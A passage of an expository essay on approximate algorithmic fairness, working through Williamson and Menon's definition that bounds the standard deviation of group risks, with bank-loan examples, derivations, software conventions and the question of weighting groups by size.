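# Approximate fairness as a small spread of group risks, measured by the standard deviation

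## What does it mean to ask that groups have nearly equal risks?

Algorithmic fairness is the part of machine learning that studies whether predictive systems serve some groups of people worse than others. Banks, courts, hospitals and employers use such systems to predict who will repay a loan, commit another crime, fall ill or do well in a job. A system that is accurate overall can still be wrong far more often about one group. Of the many definitions of fairness that researchers have proposed, one family compares how badly a predictor does, on average, in each group, and counts it as fair when these averages agree. In practice they rarely agree exactly, so anyone using such a definition also needs a measure of how far apart they are. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, proposed a definition that works with many measures of spread, and their first example was the standard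 deviation.

### Loss, risk and subgroup risk

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Its predictor, f, uses what the bank knows about an applicant to predict "will repay" or "will default", and the bank lends to the people it expects to repay. A *loss* is a number that measures how bad a prediction is, given the true outcome. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The *risk* of the predictor is its expected (average) loss over a population, which is different from credit risk. Under the zero-one loss, the risk is the error rate.

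Suppose that 1,000 people apply, 800 from group 0 and 200 from group 1, and suppose, generously, that the bank later learns the truth about all of them, including the ones it turned away. The predictor was wrong about 80 people in group 0 and 40 people in group 1. The *subgroup risk* L_s is the expected loss within group s alone, a quantity that *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017) had already defined in the same way. Here L_0 = 80/800 = 0.10 and L_1 = 40/200 = 0.20. The overall risk is 120/1,000, and it is also the average of the two subgroup risks, with each group's share of the applicants, p_s, as its weight:

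overall risk = p_0 L_0 + p_1 L_1 = 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.12

This holds for any loss and any number of groups, because a group's total loss is its size times its subgroup risk, and the groups' totals add up to the overall total. It also explains why ordinary training can neglect a small group. If the error rate in group 1 rose from 0.20 to 0.30, the overall risk would rise only from 0.12 to 0.14.

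Williamson and Menon represent the subgroup risks as a random variable, L(f), whose value is the risk of a randomly drawn applicant's group. In the example, L(f) is 0.10 with probability 0.8 and 0.20 with probability 0.2, so its expected value, E[L(f)], is the overall risk of 0.12. Individual losses vary widely because each is either 0 or 1 under the zero-one loss, but L(f) varies only as much as the group risks differ. Any statistical measure of a random variable's spread can therefore be used to describe differences between groups.

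The probabilities in L(f) can be population shares, but Williamson and Menon also allow a chosen weighting, for instance to give one group more importance or to weight all groups equally. With equal weights, the average risk in the example is 0.15 instead of 0.12, even though the predictions are the same.

### Perfect fairness, relative to a loss

Williamson and Menon call a predictor f perfectly fair with respect to a given loss if L(f) is constant, meaning that L_s(f) = L_t(f) for every pair of groups s and t. This condition does not depend on the group weights, as long as every group has nonzero weight.

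With the zero-one loss, the condition becomes equality of error rates, which was already in the literature. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, used the name "disparate mistreatment" for misclassification rates that differ between groups. They listed five such rates, including the false positive and false negative rates. The overall misclassification rate matches Williamson and Menon's condition. In their example, several classifiers decide which of six invented pedestrians, three men and three women, to stop on suspicion of carrying a weapon. One classifier is wrong about two of the men and two of the women, so it passes. Another is right about all three men and wrong about two of the women, so it fails. Because the risks can be equal without being low, the usual goal is the predictor with the lowest overall risk among those that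 meet the fairness condition.

Equal risks differ from two better-known criteria. Demographic parity compares predictions across groups, so the bank would have to approve the same share of each group whether or not the applicants go on to repay. Equalised odds, from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), compares errors separately for each true outcome, so the bank would have to refuse the same share of good payers and accept the same share of defaulters in each group. Equal risks only require the average loss to match across groups.

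A great deal therefore hangs on the loss. Williamson and Menon's view is that it should ideally capture everything that matters about the problem apart from fairness. Go back to the bank, and suppose it counts a loan to a defaulter as five times as bad as the refusal of a good payer. Of its 80 mistakes in group 0, say 40 were loans to defaulters and 40 were refusals of good payers. Of its 40 mistakes in group 1, only 5 were loans to defaulters and 35 were refusals. The subgroup risks are now:

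L_0 = (40 × 5 + 40 × 1) / 800 = 0.30

L_1 = (5 × 5 + 35 × 1) / 200 = 0.30

So the predictor that had twice the error rate in group 1 is perfectly fair under the bank's own loss, even though it wrongly refuses 17.5% of the applicants in group 1 and 5% of those in group 0. This happens because the loss counts only costs to the bank, and an applicant would weigh the errors differently.

### Why exact equality gives way to a tolerance

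One reason to relax the condition is that a bank can only tune and test its predictor on a finite sample, and risks that are equal in the sample are almost never exactly equal in the population. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, point out that one cannot even verify exact equality from a sample. Their argument is about equalised odds, but it also applies to subgroup risks. Suppose the predictor's true error rate were 0.15 in both of the bank's groups. In a sample of 800 people from one group and 200 from the other, chance alone would typically produce a gap of two or three percentage points between the observed error rates.

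In very small samples, requiring exact equality can rule out nearly every useful predictor. Woodworth and colleagues give an example with two people from one group and three from another, all with the same true outcome. The share who get a positive prediction can be 0, 1/2 or 1 among the two people, and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 among the three, so the shares can match only at 0 or 1. If this is true for both outcomes, the only predictors that satisfy equalised odds on the sample are the one that is always right, the one that is always wrong, and the ones that give everybody the same answer. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) allow for sampling error by slightly loosening each fairness constraint before they train.

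The other reason is accuracy. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, state that equality must reduce accuracy when the most accurate model has different error rates in different groups and nobody can improve it for the worst-off group. The only way to equalize the rates is then to make more mistakes in the other groups. If 0.20 is the best the bank can achieve in group 1, equality means raising the error rate in group 0 from 0.10 to 0.20, which adds 80 mistakes per 1,000 applicants without helping anybody in group 1. A bank that tolerated a gap of 0.05 would add only 40.

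How often this happens is an empirical matter. For demographic parity and a one-sided version of equalised odds, Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, showed that the loss of accuracy depends on how the probability of the target outcome is aligned with the probability of belonging to the sensitive group. Smith and colleagues usually found no loss when they studied property tax assessments in the United States, using data on 26 million sales. They measured fairness by whether owners of cheaper homes pay a higher rate relative to market value. When they added property features to simulated assessment models, gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. This is consistent with the theoretical condition, because most assessors work with sparse data and simple methods, which left room to improve both at once. A trade-off has to appear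 only when both can no longer be improved together. I would therefore put less weight on the accuracy argument than on the statistical one, which applies to every finite sample.

Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, warn that replacing an equality with a tolerance of ε on either side can change the solution in ways that are hard to foresee, and that a very small ε can make the training problem numerically unstable. They keep the equality and prove that one can approximate the best exactly fair predictor from samples, with an error that depends on the sample size, the richness of the model and the difficulty of the constraints. Because the result is still an approximation, someone who audits the finished predictor on new applicants will need a tolerance. But ε is part of the definition of the problem, and whoever chooses it should be able to justify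 the choice.

### Earlier relaxations

Williamson and Menon discuss three earlier ways to measure approximate fairness, using demographic parity as the example.

The most direct measure is the largest difference between any two groups in how often the predictor gives a particular answer. For two groups, this is the popular mean difference score. Ten groups already make 45 pairs, and comparing every pair becomes infeasible with a continuous attribute such as income. Agarwal and colleagues ease the problem for separate groups by comparing each one with the whole population, so ten groups need ten comparisons instead of 45.

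Mutual information measures how much a prediction reveals about a person's group, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. It works with many groups and with continuous attributes. Williamson and Menon object that it typically makes the training objective non-convex, so an algorithm can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but far from the best.

Covariance, E[A·S] − E[A]·E[S] for a prediction A and a sensitive attribute S, is similarly general and keeps the objective convex, but it is cruder because two quantities can have zero covariance and still depend on each other. Williamson and Menon also note that methods of this kind use one loss for accuracy and another for fairness. For example, Donini, Oneto and colleagues want to limit a gap in error rates in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints* (2018), but in training they limit the gap in a linear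 loss, (1 − y·f(x))/2, where y is +1 or −1 and f(x) is the predictor's raw score. They prove that the gap in error rates exceeds the linear gap by at most a term that reflects how far the raw scores differ, on average, from their signs. That term was small in their experiments, so the substitute worked well, but a user has to check its size each time.

### ε-approximate fairness

Williamson and Menon's Definition 3 starts from L(f) instead. A *deviation measure* 𝒟 is a function that is zero when a random quantity is constant and positive otherwise. A predictor is ε-approximately fair, with respect to a loss and a deviation measure, if the deviation of its subgroup risks is small:

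𝒟(L(f)) ≤ ε

(Williamson and Menon write a strict inequality. With "at most", ε = 0 gives perfect fairness.)

For the bank, with the zero-one loss, population shares as weights and the standard deviation as 𝒟, the calculation goes as follows. Group 0 lies 0.02 below the average risk of 0.12, and group 1 lies 0.08 above it, so

𝒟(L(f)) = √(0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.08²) = √0.0016 = 0.04

The predictor passes at ε = 0.05 and fails at ε = 0.03. If the groups had equal weight, the standard deviation would be 0.05, half the gap between their risks. The weights, which are irrelevant to perfect fairness, can therefore affect whether a predictor counts as approximately fair.

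Researchers had already bounded the difference between two groups' risks before Williamson and Menon's 2019 paper. Zafar and colleagues had let error rates differ by up to ε. Donini and colleagues had called a predictor "ε-fair" if its risks in two groups differ by at most ε, for any loss the user chooses, but their main definition covers only two groups, and within them only the people with a positive outcome (in the bank's case, those who would repay). Williamson and Menon contributed a more general definition, which takes any loss and any deviation measure and applies to any number of groups, including combinations such as sex and age band.

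The definition also applies to a continuous attribute. If S is income, the subgroup risks form a curve, with one expected loss for each income level, and 𝒟 measures how far that curve is from flat. These risks are hard to estimate from real data because almost every applicant has a different income, so each person becomes a group of one and the estimate of a "subgroup risk" is a single person's loss. Williamson and Menon ran an experiment of this sort on census data, with nearly every individual in a separate group.

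The definition is general because it leaves the choice of 𝒟 open, but this means the same ε can be strict under one measure and lax under another. Williamson and Menon took their candidates for 𝒟 from mathematical finance, where a "risk measure" condenses the possible losses on an investment into one number. Their paper's title comes from this term. They developed a training method using conditional value at risk, which averages the highest subgroup risks. They used the standard deviation as an illustration, to show that for two groups the new definition agrees with the older practice of looking at the gap between their risks.

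## Why is the standard deviation of two group risks half their difference?

The standard deviation describes how far the values of a random quantity typically lie from their mean. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, with each value weighted by its probability. For two groups with risks L_0 and L_1, this equals the gap between the risks, |L_0 − L_1|, times a factor that depends on the group weights. The factor is one half when the weights are equal and smaller when they are not.

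### Equal weights

Give each group a weight of ½. The average risk, μ, is then the midpoint between the two subgroup risks:

μ = ½L_0 + ½L_1

Subtracting it from each risk gives

L_0 − μ = ½(L_0 − L_1)

L_1 − μ = −½(L_0 − L_1)

So one group lies above the average and the other below it, both by half the gap. Squaring removes the signs, and the average of two equal squares is the same square again:

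σ² = ½ × ¼(L_0 − L_1)² + ½ × ¼(L_0 − L_1)² = ¼(L_0 − L_1)²

σ = ½|L_0 − L_1|

The absolute value is there because a standard deviation is never negative. It also makes σ the same whichever group has the higher risk.

Williamson and Menon start from a different formula for the variance (the square of the standard deviation), the average of the squares minus the square of the average. It leads to the same place:

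σ² = ½(L_0² + L_1²) − ¼(L_0 + L_1)² = ¼(L_0 − L_1)²

For the bank, with error rates of 0.10 and 0.20, this is the 0.05 given earlier.

### Unequal weights

Now let p be the weight of group 1, which leaves 1 − p for group 0. The average risk moves towards the heavier group:

μ = (1 − p)L_0 + pL_1

L_0 − μ = p(L_0 − L_1)

L_1 − μ = −(1 − p)(L_0 − L_1)

Each group's distance from the average is the gap times the *other* group's weight. With the bank's population shares (p = 0.2), this gives the distances of 0.02 and 0.08 found earlier. Squaring these distances and averaging them with the weights gives

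σ² = (1 − p)p²(L_0 − L_1)² + p(1 − p)²(L_0 − L_1)²

Both terms contain p(1 − p)(L_0 − L_1)². Once that is taken outside the brackets, what remains inside is p + (1 − p), which is 1. Therefore

σ = √(p(1 − p)) × |L_0 − L_1|

For the bank, √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, and 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04, which matches the longer calculation earlier. At p = ½ the factor is √¼ = ½, as before.

A shorter derivation of the same formula also shows where the factor comes from. Let S be 1 for an applicant from group 1 and 0 for an applicant from group 0, so that the applicant's group risk is L_0 + (L_1 − L_0)S. Adding a constant to a random quantity doesn't change its standard deviation, and multiplying the quantity by a constant multiplies its standard deviation by the constant's absolute value. So σ is |L_1 − L_0| times the standard deviation of S, which is √(p(1 − p)), the same as for a biased coin that lands heads with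 probability p. This factor depends only on the group weights, while the predictor determines the gap |L_1 − L_0|.

The spread shrinks as the groups become more unequal in size, even if the gap between their risks stays the same. A variance is half the average squared difference between two independent draws. If the bank picks two applicants at random, with replacement, their group risks differ only if they come from different groups, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). That probability is 50% when the groups are equally large and about 2% when one group is 1% of the applicants.

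| Weight of the smaller group, p | Factor √(p(1 − p)) | σ when the gap is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.433 | 0.0433 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 0.0995 | 0.00995 |

The factor falls slowly at first as the group weights become unequal. When one group has a quarter of the weight, the factor is only 13% below its maximum of ½, so ½ is a tolerable approximation for moderately unequal groups. When one group's weight p is very small, the factor is close to √p. At a weight of 1% it is a fifth of the maximum, so a fixed limit on σ protects a small minority much less than its members might expect.

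The formula is symmetric in p and 1 − p. If a 10% minority has a risk of 0.20 and the majority 0.10, σ is 0.03. Swapping the two risks leaves σ at 0.03, although the average risk rises from 0.11 to 0.19.

### The condition missing from Example 4

In Example 4 of their paper, Williamson and Menon use the standard deviation as the deviation measure for two groups and write ½|L_0 − L_1| without any condition on the weights. But their L(f) uses population shares unless the user chooses other weights, and with shares p and 1 − p the factor is √(p(1 − p)). Since p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)², the factor is ½ only when p = ½. For any other split, Example 4 is wrong unless the two risks are equal.

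With equal weights, Example 4 holds for any two groups, however different in size. They introduce this option only later, in section 6.1, where they note that the choice of weights also affects the deviation measure. They may have had equal weights in mind all along, because their conditional-value-at-risk objective for a finite sample counts each group's average loss once, regardless of how many people are in the group.

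The slip matters little to Williamson and Menon's argument, because their new definition agrees with the older ones whatever constant multiplies the gap. It doesn't affect their main experiments either, because in the conference version they report the average and the absolute difference of the two subgroup risks, neither of which involves the constant.

The choice of weights does matter when someone uses the formula to turn a tolerance into a permitted gap. Suppose the tolerance on σ is 0.04 and one group is 10% of the population. Example 4 implies that the gap can be at most 0.08, but with population shares the limit is 0.04/0.3, or about 0.133. The same factor of ½ appears in Example 5, where the penalty added to the average risk is λ times the standard deviation, written as (λ/2) times the gap. With a 10% minority and population shares, the penalty would be 0.3λ times the gap.

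### Why the factor cannot exceed one half

For two groups, the identity p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)² shows that the standard deviation is at most half the difference between the risks. More generally, by Popoviciu's inequality, the standard deviation of any random quantity is at most half its range, the distance between its highest and lowest possible values.

The average squared distance from a point is smallest when that point is the mean, so the variance is at most the average squared distance from the midpoint of the range. No value is further from the midpoint than half the range, so the variance is at most the square of half the range. Taking square roots shows that the standard deviation is at most half the range. The two are equal only when every value is at one end of the range or the other and the mean is the midpoint, which requires half the probability to be at each end.

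Two subgroup risks always lie at the ends of their own range, so equal weights are the only other requirement for σ to equal half the range. With more groups, some risks usually lie in between, and σ is then less than half the range even if all the weights are equal. If ten groups have risks between 0.10 and 0.20, σ is at most 0.05, and it reaches 0.05 only if groups with half the total weight have a risk of 0.10 and the rest have a risk of 0.20. The inequality also gives a quick check on a published figure, because the risks of the best-served and worst-served groups must differ by at least twice the standard deviation.

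The Bhatia–Davis inequality gives a sharper bound when the average is also known. The variance is at most the distance from the average to the maximum times the distance from the average to the minimum. For two groups this is an equality, so σ is the geometric mean of their distances from the average risk. The bank's groups are 0.02 and 0.08 away from an average of 0.12, so σ = √(0.02 × 0.08) = 0.04. This formula is useful for checking a report that gives the overall risk and the two subgroup risks but omits the group sizes.

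### Two formulas in common software

The equal-weights calculation above uses the population formula, which divides the sum of the squared distances by the number of groups, K. The sample formula divides by K − 1 instead. With two groups, K − 1 is 1, so the variance equals the sum of the squares, ½(L_0 − L_1)², and the standard deviation is |L_0 − L_1|/√2 rather than |L_0 − L_1|/2.

Risks of 0.10 and 0.20 can therefore have three different "standard deviations":

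- Equal weights, population formula: √((0.05² + 0.05²)/2) = 0.05
- A 10% minority with the higher risk, population shares as weights: √(0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.09²) = 0.03
- Equal weights, sample formula: √((0.05² + 0.05²)/1) ≈ 0.071

The last figure is more than half the gap, but it does not violate Popoviciu's inequality, because the sample formula does not compute the standard deviation of the two values as they stand. It divides by 1, which gives each of the two squared deviations a weight of 1, so the weights add up to 2 rather than 1.

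Programs follow different conventions about which of the two formulas to use. NumPy, the Python library for numerical arrays, divides by N, the number of values, unless the user changes a setting called ddof from 0 to 1. An example in its documentation computes the standard deviations of the pairs [1, 2] and [3, 4], and each is 0.5, half the difference. pandas, the Python library for tables of data, sets ddof to 1 by default and so divides by N − 1. According to its documentation, users can set ddof to 0 to match NumPy. An analyst who uses pandas to compute the standard deviation of the bank's two error rates will get 0.071, while a colleague who uses NumPy will get 0.05. If the tolerance is 0.06, the analyst will fail the predictor and the colleague will pass it.

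The difference is deliberate. Molden (2014), in *Standard Deviation (std)*, a post to the NumPy mailing list, defended both defaults. He thought that pandas, a data analysis package, was right to match statistical software such as SPSS, and that NumPy, a low-level library, should return the uncorrected figure. He pointed out that users can multiply this figure by √(n/(n − 1)) to get the corrected one. For two groups the factor is √2, an increase of 41%. For ten groups the increase is only about 5%, so the choice of formula matters most when there are two groups, as in Example 4.

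The population formula, which divides by N, is the right one for Definition 3. The sample formula divides by N − 1 and is for estimating a larger population's variance from a random sample. Dividing by N would make that estimate too low on average, because the distances are measured from the sample's own mean. The documentation for *std* in the Array API standard, a common specification for array libraries, also recommends N for an entire population and N − 1 for a sample. If the bank wants to compare men with women, those two groups are all the groups in the comparison, not a random sample from a longer list.

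The applicants within each group may well be a sample, but dividing by K − 1 does not remove the separate error that this sampling causes. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, use K − 1 to define the variance of a model's performance across groups and show that sampling error still inflates it. With two groups, the square root of their variance is the gap divided by √2, rather than half of it. A tolerance taken from Williamson and Menon is therefore on a different scale from a value computed with Lum and colleagues' formula.

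Neither default accounts for group sizes. Given the pair (0.10, 0.20), the software weights the two numbers equally, whether they stand for 800 and 200 people or for 990 and 10. To use population shares, the analyst can make a column with one row per applicant and enter the risk of that applicant's *group* in each row. The bank's column has 800 entries of 0.10 and 200 of 0.20. NumPy's default then gives 0.04 and the pandas default gives 0.04002, so the two formulas nearly agree for a column this long. Entering the applicants' own losses instead would be a mistake. Those are zeros and ones with an average of 0.12, and their standard deviation is about 0.325. Most of that comes from the difference between right and wrong predictions within each group, and it would be nearly as large if the two groups had identical error rates.

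### Error rates and the mean-difference score

With the zero-one loss, a subgroup risk is an error rate, and the equal-weights formula becomes

σ = ½|P(f(X) ≠ Y | S = 0) − P(f(X) ≠ Y | S = 1)|

Here f(X) is the prediction and Y is the true outcome. Williamson and Menon equate this expression with Calders and Verwer's mean-difference score, applied to error rates. The comparison is helpful, but the two quantities are not quite the same.

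Calders and Verwer (2010), in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, wanted to make the decisions of a simple probabilistic classifier independent of a sensitive attribute such as gender. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, write Calders and Verwer's score as the probability that a member of the unprotected group receives the favourable decision, minus the same probability for the protected group. Unlike σ, this score compares decisions instead of errors, has no factor of ½, and can be negative.

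One of Calders and Verwer's methods uses the sign of the score to decide when to stop adjusting a trained classifier. At each small step, if the classifier gives fewer favourable decisions than the training data contain, the algorithm makes them more likely for the protected group. Otherwise, it makes them less likely for the unprotected group. It then recalculates the score and continues as long as the score is positive, meaning that the protected group is at a disadvantage. A standard deviation could not serve as this stopping rule, because it is positive whichever group is at a disadvantage.

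In the bank example, suppose that three quarters of each group would repay. In group 0, 600 of the 800 applicants are good payers. The bank wrongly refuses 40 of them and wrongly accepts 40 defaulters, so it approves 600 people, or 75%. In group 1, 150 of the 200 applicants are good payers. The bank wrongly refuses 35 of them and wrongly accepts 5 defaulters, so it approves 120 people, or 60%. The original mean-difference score is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15. The error rates differ by 0.10, and their standard deviation, with equal weights, is 0.05.

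*A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) defines the mean difference as the average of a target variable in the general group minus its average in the protected group. The target can be a number or a yes-or-no decision. If the target is each person's loss and group 1 is the protected group, the mean difference is L_0 − L_1. Its absolute value is the gap between the group risks, and σ is half that gap when the groups have equal weights. A limit of 0.05 on the mean difference in error rates therefore corresponds to a limit of 0.025 on σ, and using 0.05 for σ would allow a gap twice as large as intended.

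Žliobaitė's survey also contains an identity that gives the half-gap a concrete meaning. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random member of one group has a higher value than a random member of the other, with ties counted as half. For a target with two values, it equals one half plus half the mean difference. Applied to errors, the AUC is the chance that the predictor treats a random applicant from the bank's group 1 worse than a random applicant from group 2, with a coin toss if it is right about both or wrong about both. This chance is 0.2 × 0.9 + ½ × 0.74 = 0.55, where 0.74 is the probability of a tie. If the groups had equal risks, it would be 0.50, and the excess of 0.05 is the standard deviation with equal weights.

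### Ranking predictors

With two groups and fixed weights, the standard deviation σ is the gap times √(p(1 − p)), which is the same positive number for every predictor, so σ and the gap rank predictors the same way. If a bank compares 50 candidate models on the same applicants, the model with the smallest σ also has the smallest gap, and a model with half the σ of another has half its gap. A limit of ε on σ admits the same models as a limit of ε/√(p(1 − p)) on the gap. Population shares, equal weights and the sample formula all rank and admit the same models, provided that the analyst treats every model the same way and converts the tolerance to match.

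With two groups, the standard deviation is the gap between their risks multiplied by a scale factor. The gap is the better number to publish because readers can interpret it without knowing the weights or the software's default setting. Lum and colleagues also regard the two-group case as straightforward, and give the absolute difference in false positive rates as an example of a suitable measure.

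Ranking by σ can differ from ranking by the gap when the group weights vary. Suppose one branch of the bank has a 10% minority and a gap of 0.15, while another has two equally large groups and a gap of 0.10. Weighting the groups by population share gives a σ of 0.045 at the first branch and 0.05 at the second, so the branch with the larger gap appears fairer. Equal weights would give 0.075 and 0.05, and the branch with the smaller gap would appear fairer.

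Weights can also vary between predictors at a single branch if the loss covers only the people each predictor selects. Suppose the bank compares default rates among the applicants it *approves* and weights each group by its share of the approved applicants. A model that approves fewer people from group 1 then reduces that group's weight. If group 1 is the smaller group among those approved, σ falls even when both default rates stay the same. The bank can avoid this by fixing the weights before it compares the models.

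## What does a bound on the standard deviation guarantee to each group?

A tolerance ε on σ limits the overall spread of the group risks, but how far one group's risk can be from the average also depends on that group's weight. With two groups of weights p and 1 − p, the largest gap allowed between their risks is exactly ε/√(p(1 − p)). This is 2ε when the weights are equal and about 10ε when the weights are population shares and the minority is 1% of the population. In the second case, the minority's risk can differ from the average by nearly the whole gap, because the average is so close to the majority's risk.

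### A bound for any number of groups

Let μ be the average risk and d_s = L_s − μ the distance of group s from it. The weighted distances of all the groups add up to zero, so if one group is above the average, the others must balance it:

p_s d_s = −Σ p_t d_t (summing over every group t other than s)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how large such a sum can be. The square of a sum of products is at most the product of the two sums of squares. Here each product is √p_t times √p_t d_t, so

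(p_s d_s)² ≤ (Σ p_t)(Σ p_t d_t²) = (1 − p_s)(σ² − p_s d_s²)

The last bracket is the variance minus group s's own contribution to it. Moving the d_s² terms to the left gives p_s d_s²(p_s + 1 − p_s), which is just p_s d_s². Therefore p_s d_s² ≤ (1 − p_s)σ², and

|L_s − μ| ≤ σ√((1 − p_s)/p_s)

The two sides are equal when all the other groups have equal risks, so σ and p_s alone cannot give a tighter bound.

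Suppose ε = 0.02 and a group is 1% of the population. The square root is √99, or about 9.95, so the group's risk can be up to 0.199 above the average. If the average error rate is 0.12, the predictor could be wrong about 32% of this group and 11.8% of everybody else, and still pass. If the group were smaller than about 1 in 1,900, the predictor could be wrong about every member and still pass. The risk of a group that is half the population could differ from the average by at most 0.02.

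The bound also applies to several groups merged into one, because replacing their separate risks with their average cannot increase σ. So the groups whose risks exceed the average by t or more together make up at most ε²/(ε² + t²) of the population, a result known as Cantelli's inequality. With ε = 0.02 and t = 0.10, this limit is 3.8%. A bound on σ with population shares therefore guarantees that few people belong to badly served groups, but it guarantees much less to any particular small group.

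A similar argument limits the gap between any two groups. Their two contributions to the variance, p_s d_s² + p_t d_t², cannot exceed σ², and applying Cauchy–Schwarz to d_s − d_t gives

|L_s − L_t| ≤ σ√(1/p_s + 1/p_t)

With only two groups, this is the exact formula again, since 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)).

### Many groups with equal weights

If K groups have equal weights, every p_s is 1/K, and a group's risk can differ from the average by at most σ√(K − 1). Statisticians call this Samuelson's inequality. The average here is the plain average of the group risks, not the overall risk. The guarantee depends on the number of groups, not their sizes. One of 100 equally weighted groups has the same guarantee as a 1% minority weighted by population share.

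The bound on the gap between two groups becomes σ√(2K). It holds for the best-served and worst-served groups too, so it limits the range of the risks. Together with Popoviciu's inequality, it places σ between two multiples of the range:

range/√(2K) ≤ σ ≤ range/2

When K = 2, both ends are half the range. As K grows, the upper end stays the same and the lower end falls towards zero. The standard deviation is at the lower end when one group has the highest risk, another has the lowest and the rest are halfway between.

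For σ = 0.02, the range is therefore at least 0.04, and the table shows how large it can be.

| Equally weighted groups, K | Largest possible range | Largest distance of one group from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.060 |
| 50 | 0.200 | 0.140 |
| 100 | 0.283 | 0.199 |

If a bank keeps ε at 0.02 but goes from comparing two groups to comparing 50, its guarantee to each group becomes much weaker, even if it weights all the groups equally.

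### People or groups?

Researchers who measure health inequality face the same choice of weights. One of their usual measures is the standard deviation weighted by population share, which the World Health Organization (WHO) lists as the "between-group standard deviation" in *Annex 11. Overview of summary measures of health inequality*. WHO treats the choice of weights partly as a value judgement. Its *Chapter 19. Assessing inequality using summary measures of health inequality* explains that weighted measures treat all individuals equally, while unweighted measures treat all subgroups equally. The chapter gives the example of a small Indigenous population, whose disadvantage a weighted measure would fail to capture.

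Equal weights have a drawback too, because they hide changes in group size. WHO's *Chapter 22. Interpreting summary measures of health inequality* notes that if the number of homeless people doubled, a weighted measure would reflect the change, but an unweighted comparison of homeless people with everybody else would not.

Weighting by size can also make inequality look larger. The same chapter measures inequality in vaccination coverage across the regions of Ethiopia by how far they lag, on average, behind the best region, Addis Ababa. In 2000, coverage was 81% in Addis Ababa and at most 21% in the three largest regions, which had 89% of the population. The weighted measure therefore showed more inequality than the unweighted one. Weighting would have made the standard deviation smaller, because it measures distance from the average, which the three large regions almost entirely determine,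 and Addis Ababa had only 1.5% of the weight. So σ tends to be insensitive to small groups because of its reference point as well as its weights.

When groups are weighted equally, a very small group can decide whether a predictor passes. Suppose a bank compares ten groups, nine with 1,000 applicants each and one with 10. The predictor's true error rate is 0.12 in every group, so it is perfectly fair, and the observed rate in each large group is also 0.12. With equal weights and ε = 0.02, the predictor passes only if it is wrong about exactly one of the ten people in the small group. No mistakes would give a σ of 0.036, and two would give 0.024. The chance of exactly one mistake is 38%, so this perfectly fair predictor has a 62% chance of failing. If groups are weighted by population share instead, the small group has so little effect that the predictor would pass even if it were wrong about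 seven of the ten.

Such groups are common in practice. Lum and colleagues found that in the Adult income dataset, a standard benchmark, some combinations of race and gender contain fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one person. They warn against dropping small groups from the analysis, which could further marginalise people who are already marginalised.

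### The case for weighting by size

The best-known defence of size weighting comes from research on audits that cover a very large number of groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, wanted to protect combinations of attributes, such as black women, as well as each attribute separately. With d yes-or-no attributes there are 2^d combinations, and many will be tiny. Their definition of fairness requires, for every group g,

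(share of the population in g) × |acceptance rate in g − overall acceptance rate| ≤ γ

Kearns and colleagues also define a version for false positive rates. An auditor may ignore small enough groups and slight enough differences, and a single tolerance γ controls both allowances. They argue that both allowances are necessary for statistical reasons. If an auditor could pick any group, every imperfect classifier would be unfair to the group of people it got wrong.

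Multiplying the difference by the group's share makes estimation much easier. An auditor can estimate a group's acceptance rate only from its members, and for a group with a 0.1% share, a sample of 10,000 people provides about ten. But the product of the share and the difference equals the absolute covariance between being accepted and belonging to the group, which everyone in the sample helps to estimate. Kearns and colleagues prove that a large enough sample gives accurate estimates of this product for all the groups at once, however small some of them are, provided the rules defining the groups are not too complex. A tiny group's acceptance rate is still hard to estimate, but the error matters little once the auditor multiplies it by the group's share.

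Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering*, give a different reason. They want a clustering algorithm to spread each subgroup over the clusters in the same proportions as the whole population. Suppose there are two equally large clusters and a subgroup with one member. That person is in one cluster, so the subgroup's proportions are 100% and 0% instead of 50% and 50%. The absolute differences add up to 1, whichever cluster that is. If the fairness measure is the largest such total for any subgroup, one person keeps it at 1 or more. Multiplying each subgroup's total by its share of the n people reduces that person's contribution to 1/n. Error rates have the same problem, because the observed error rate of a single person is always 0 or 1.

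This is a good reason not to demand equality for groups of one, but size weighting leaves far more than those groups unprotected. Lee and colleagues tested their method on a dataset with 1,180 subgroups, and the lowest weighted gap they report for it is 0.0056. A subgroup of average size has a share of about 0.00085, and its absolute differences can add up to at most 2, so its weighted gap can't exceed 0.0017. The method could put every member of such a subgroup in the same cluster without affecting the reported figure.

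A bound on the standard deviation limits small groups' differences from the average more tightly than the rule of Kearns and colleagues does. It multiplies a small group's difference by roughly the square root of the group's share of the population, while their rule multiplies it by the share itself. If the standard deviation is bounded by ε = 0.02 and their rule uses γ = 0.01, both let a group with half the population differ from the average by 0.02. A group with 1% of the population could then differ by up to 0.199 under the standard deviation bound and by up to 1 under their rule, which is no limit for an error rate.

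Another advantage of weighting groups by population share is that merging groups cannot increase σ. A limit on σ across all combinations of sex and ethnicity therefore also applies to the comparison of men with women. With equal weights, the limit might not apply to that comparison, because the unweighted average risk of several groups of women is generally not the risk of women as a whole.

### The case against

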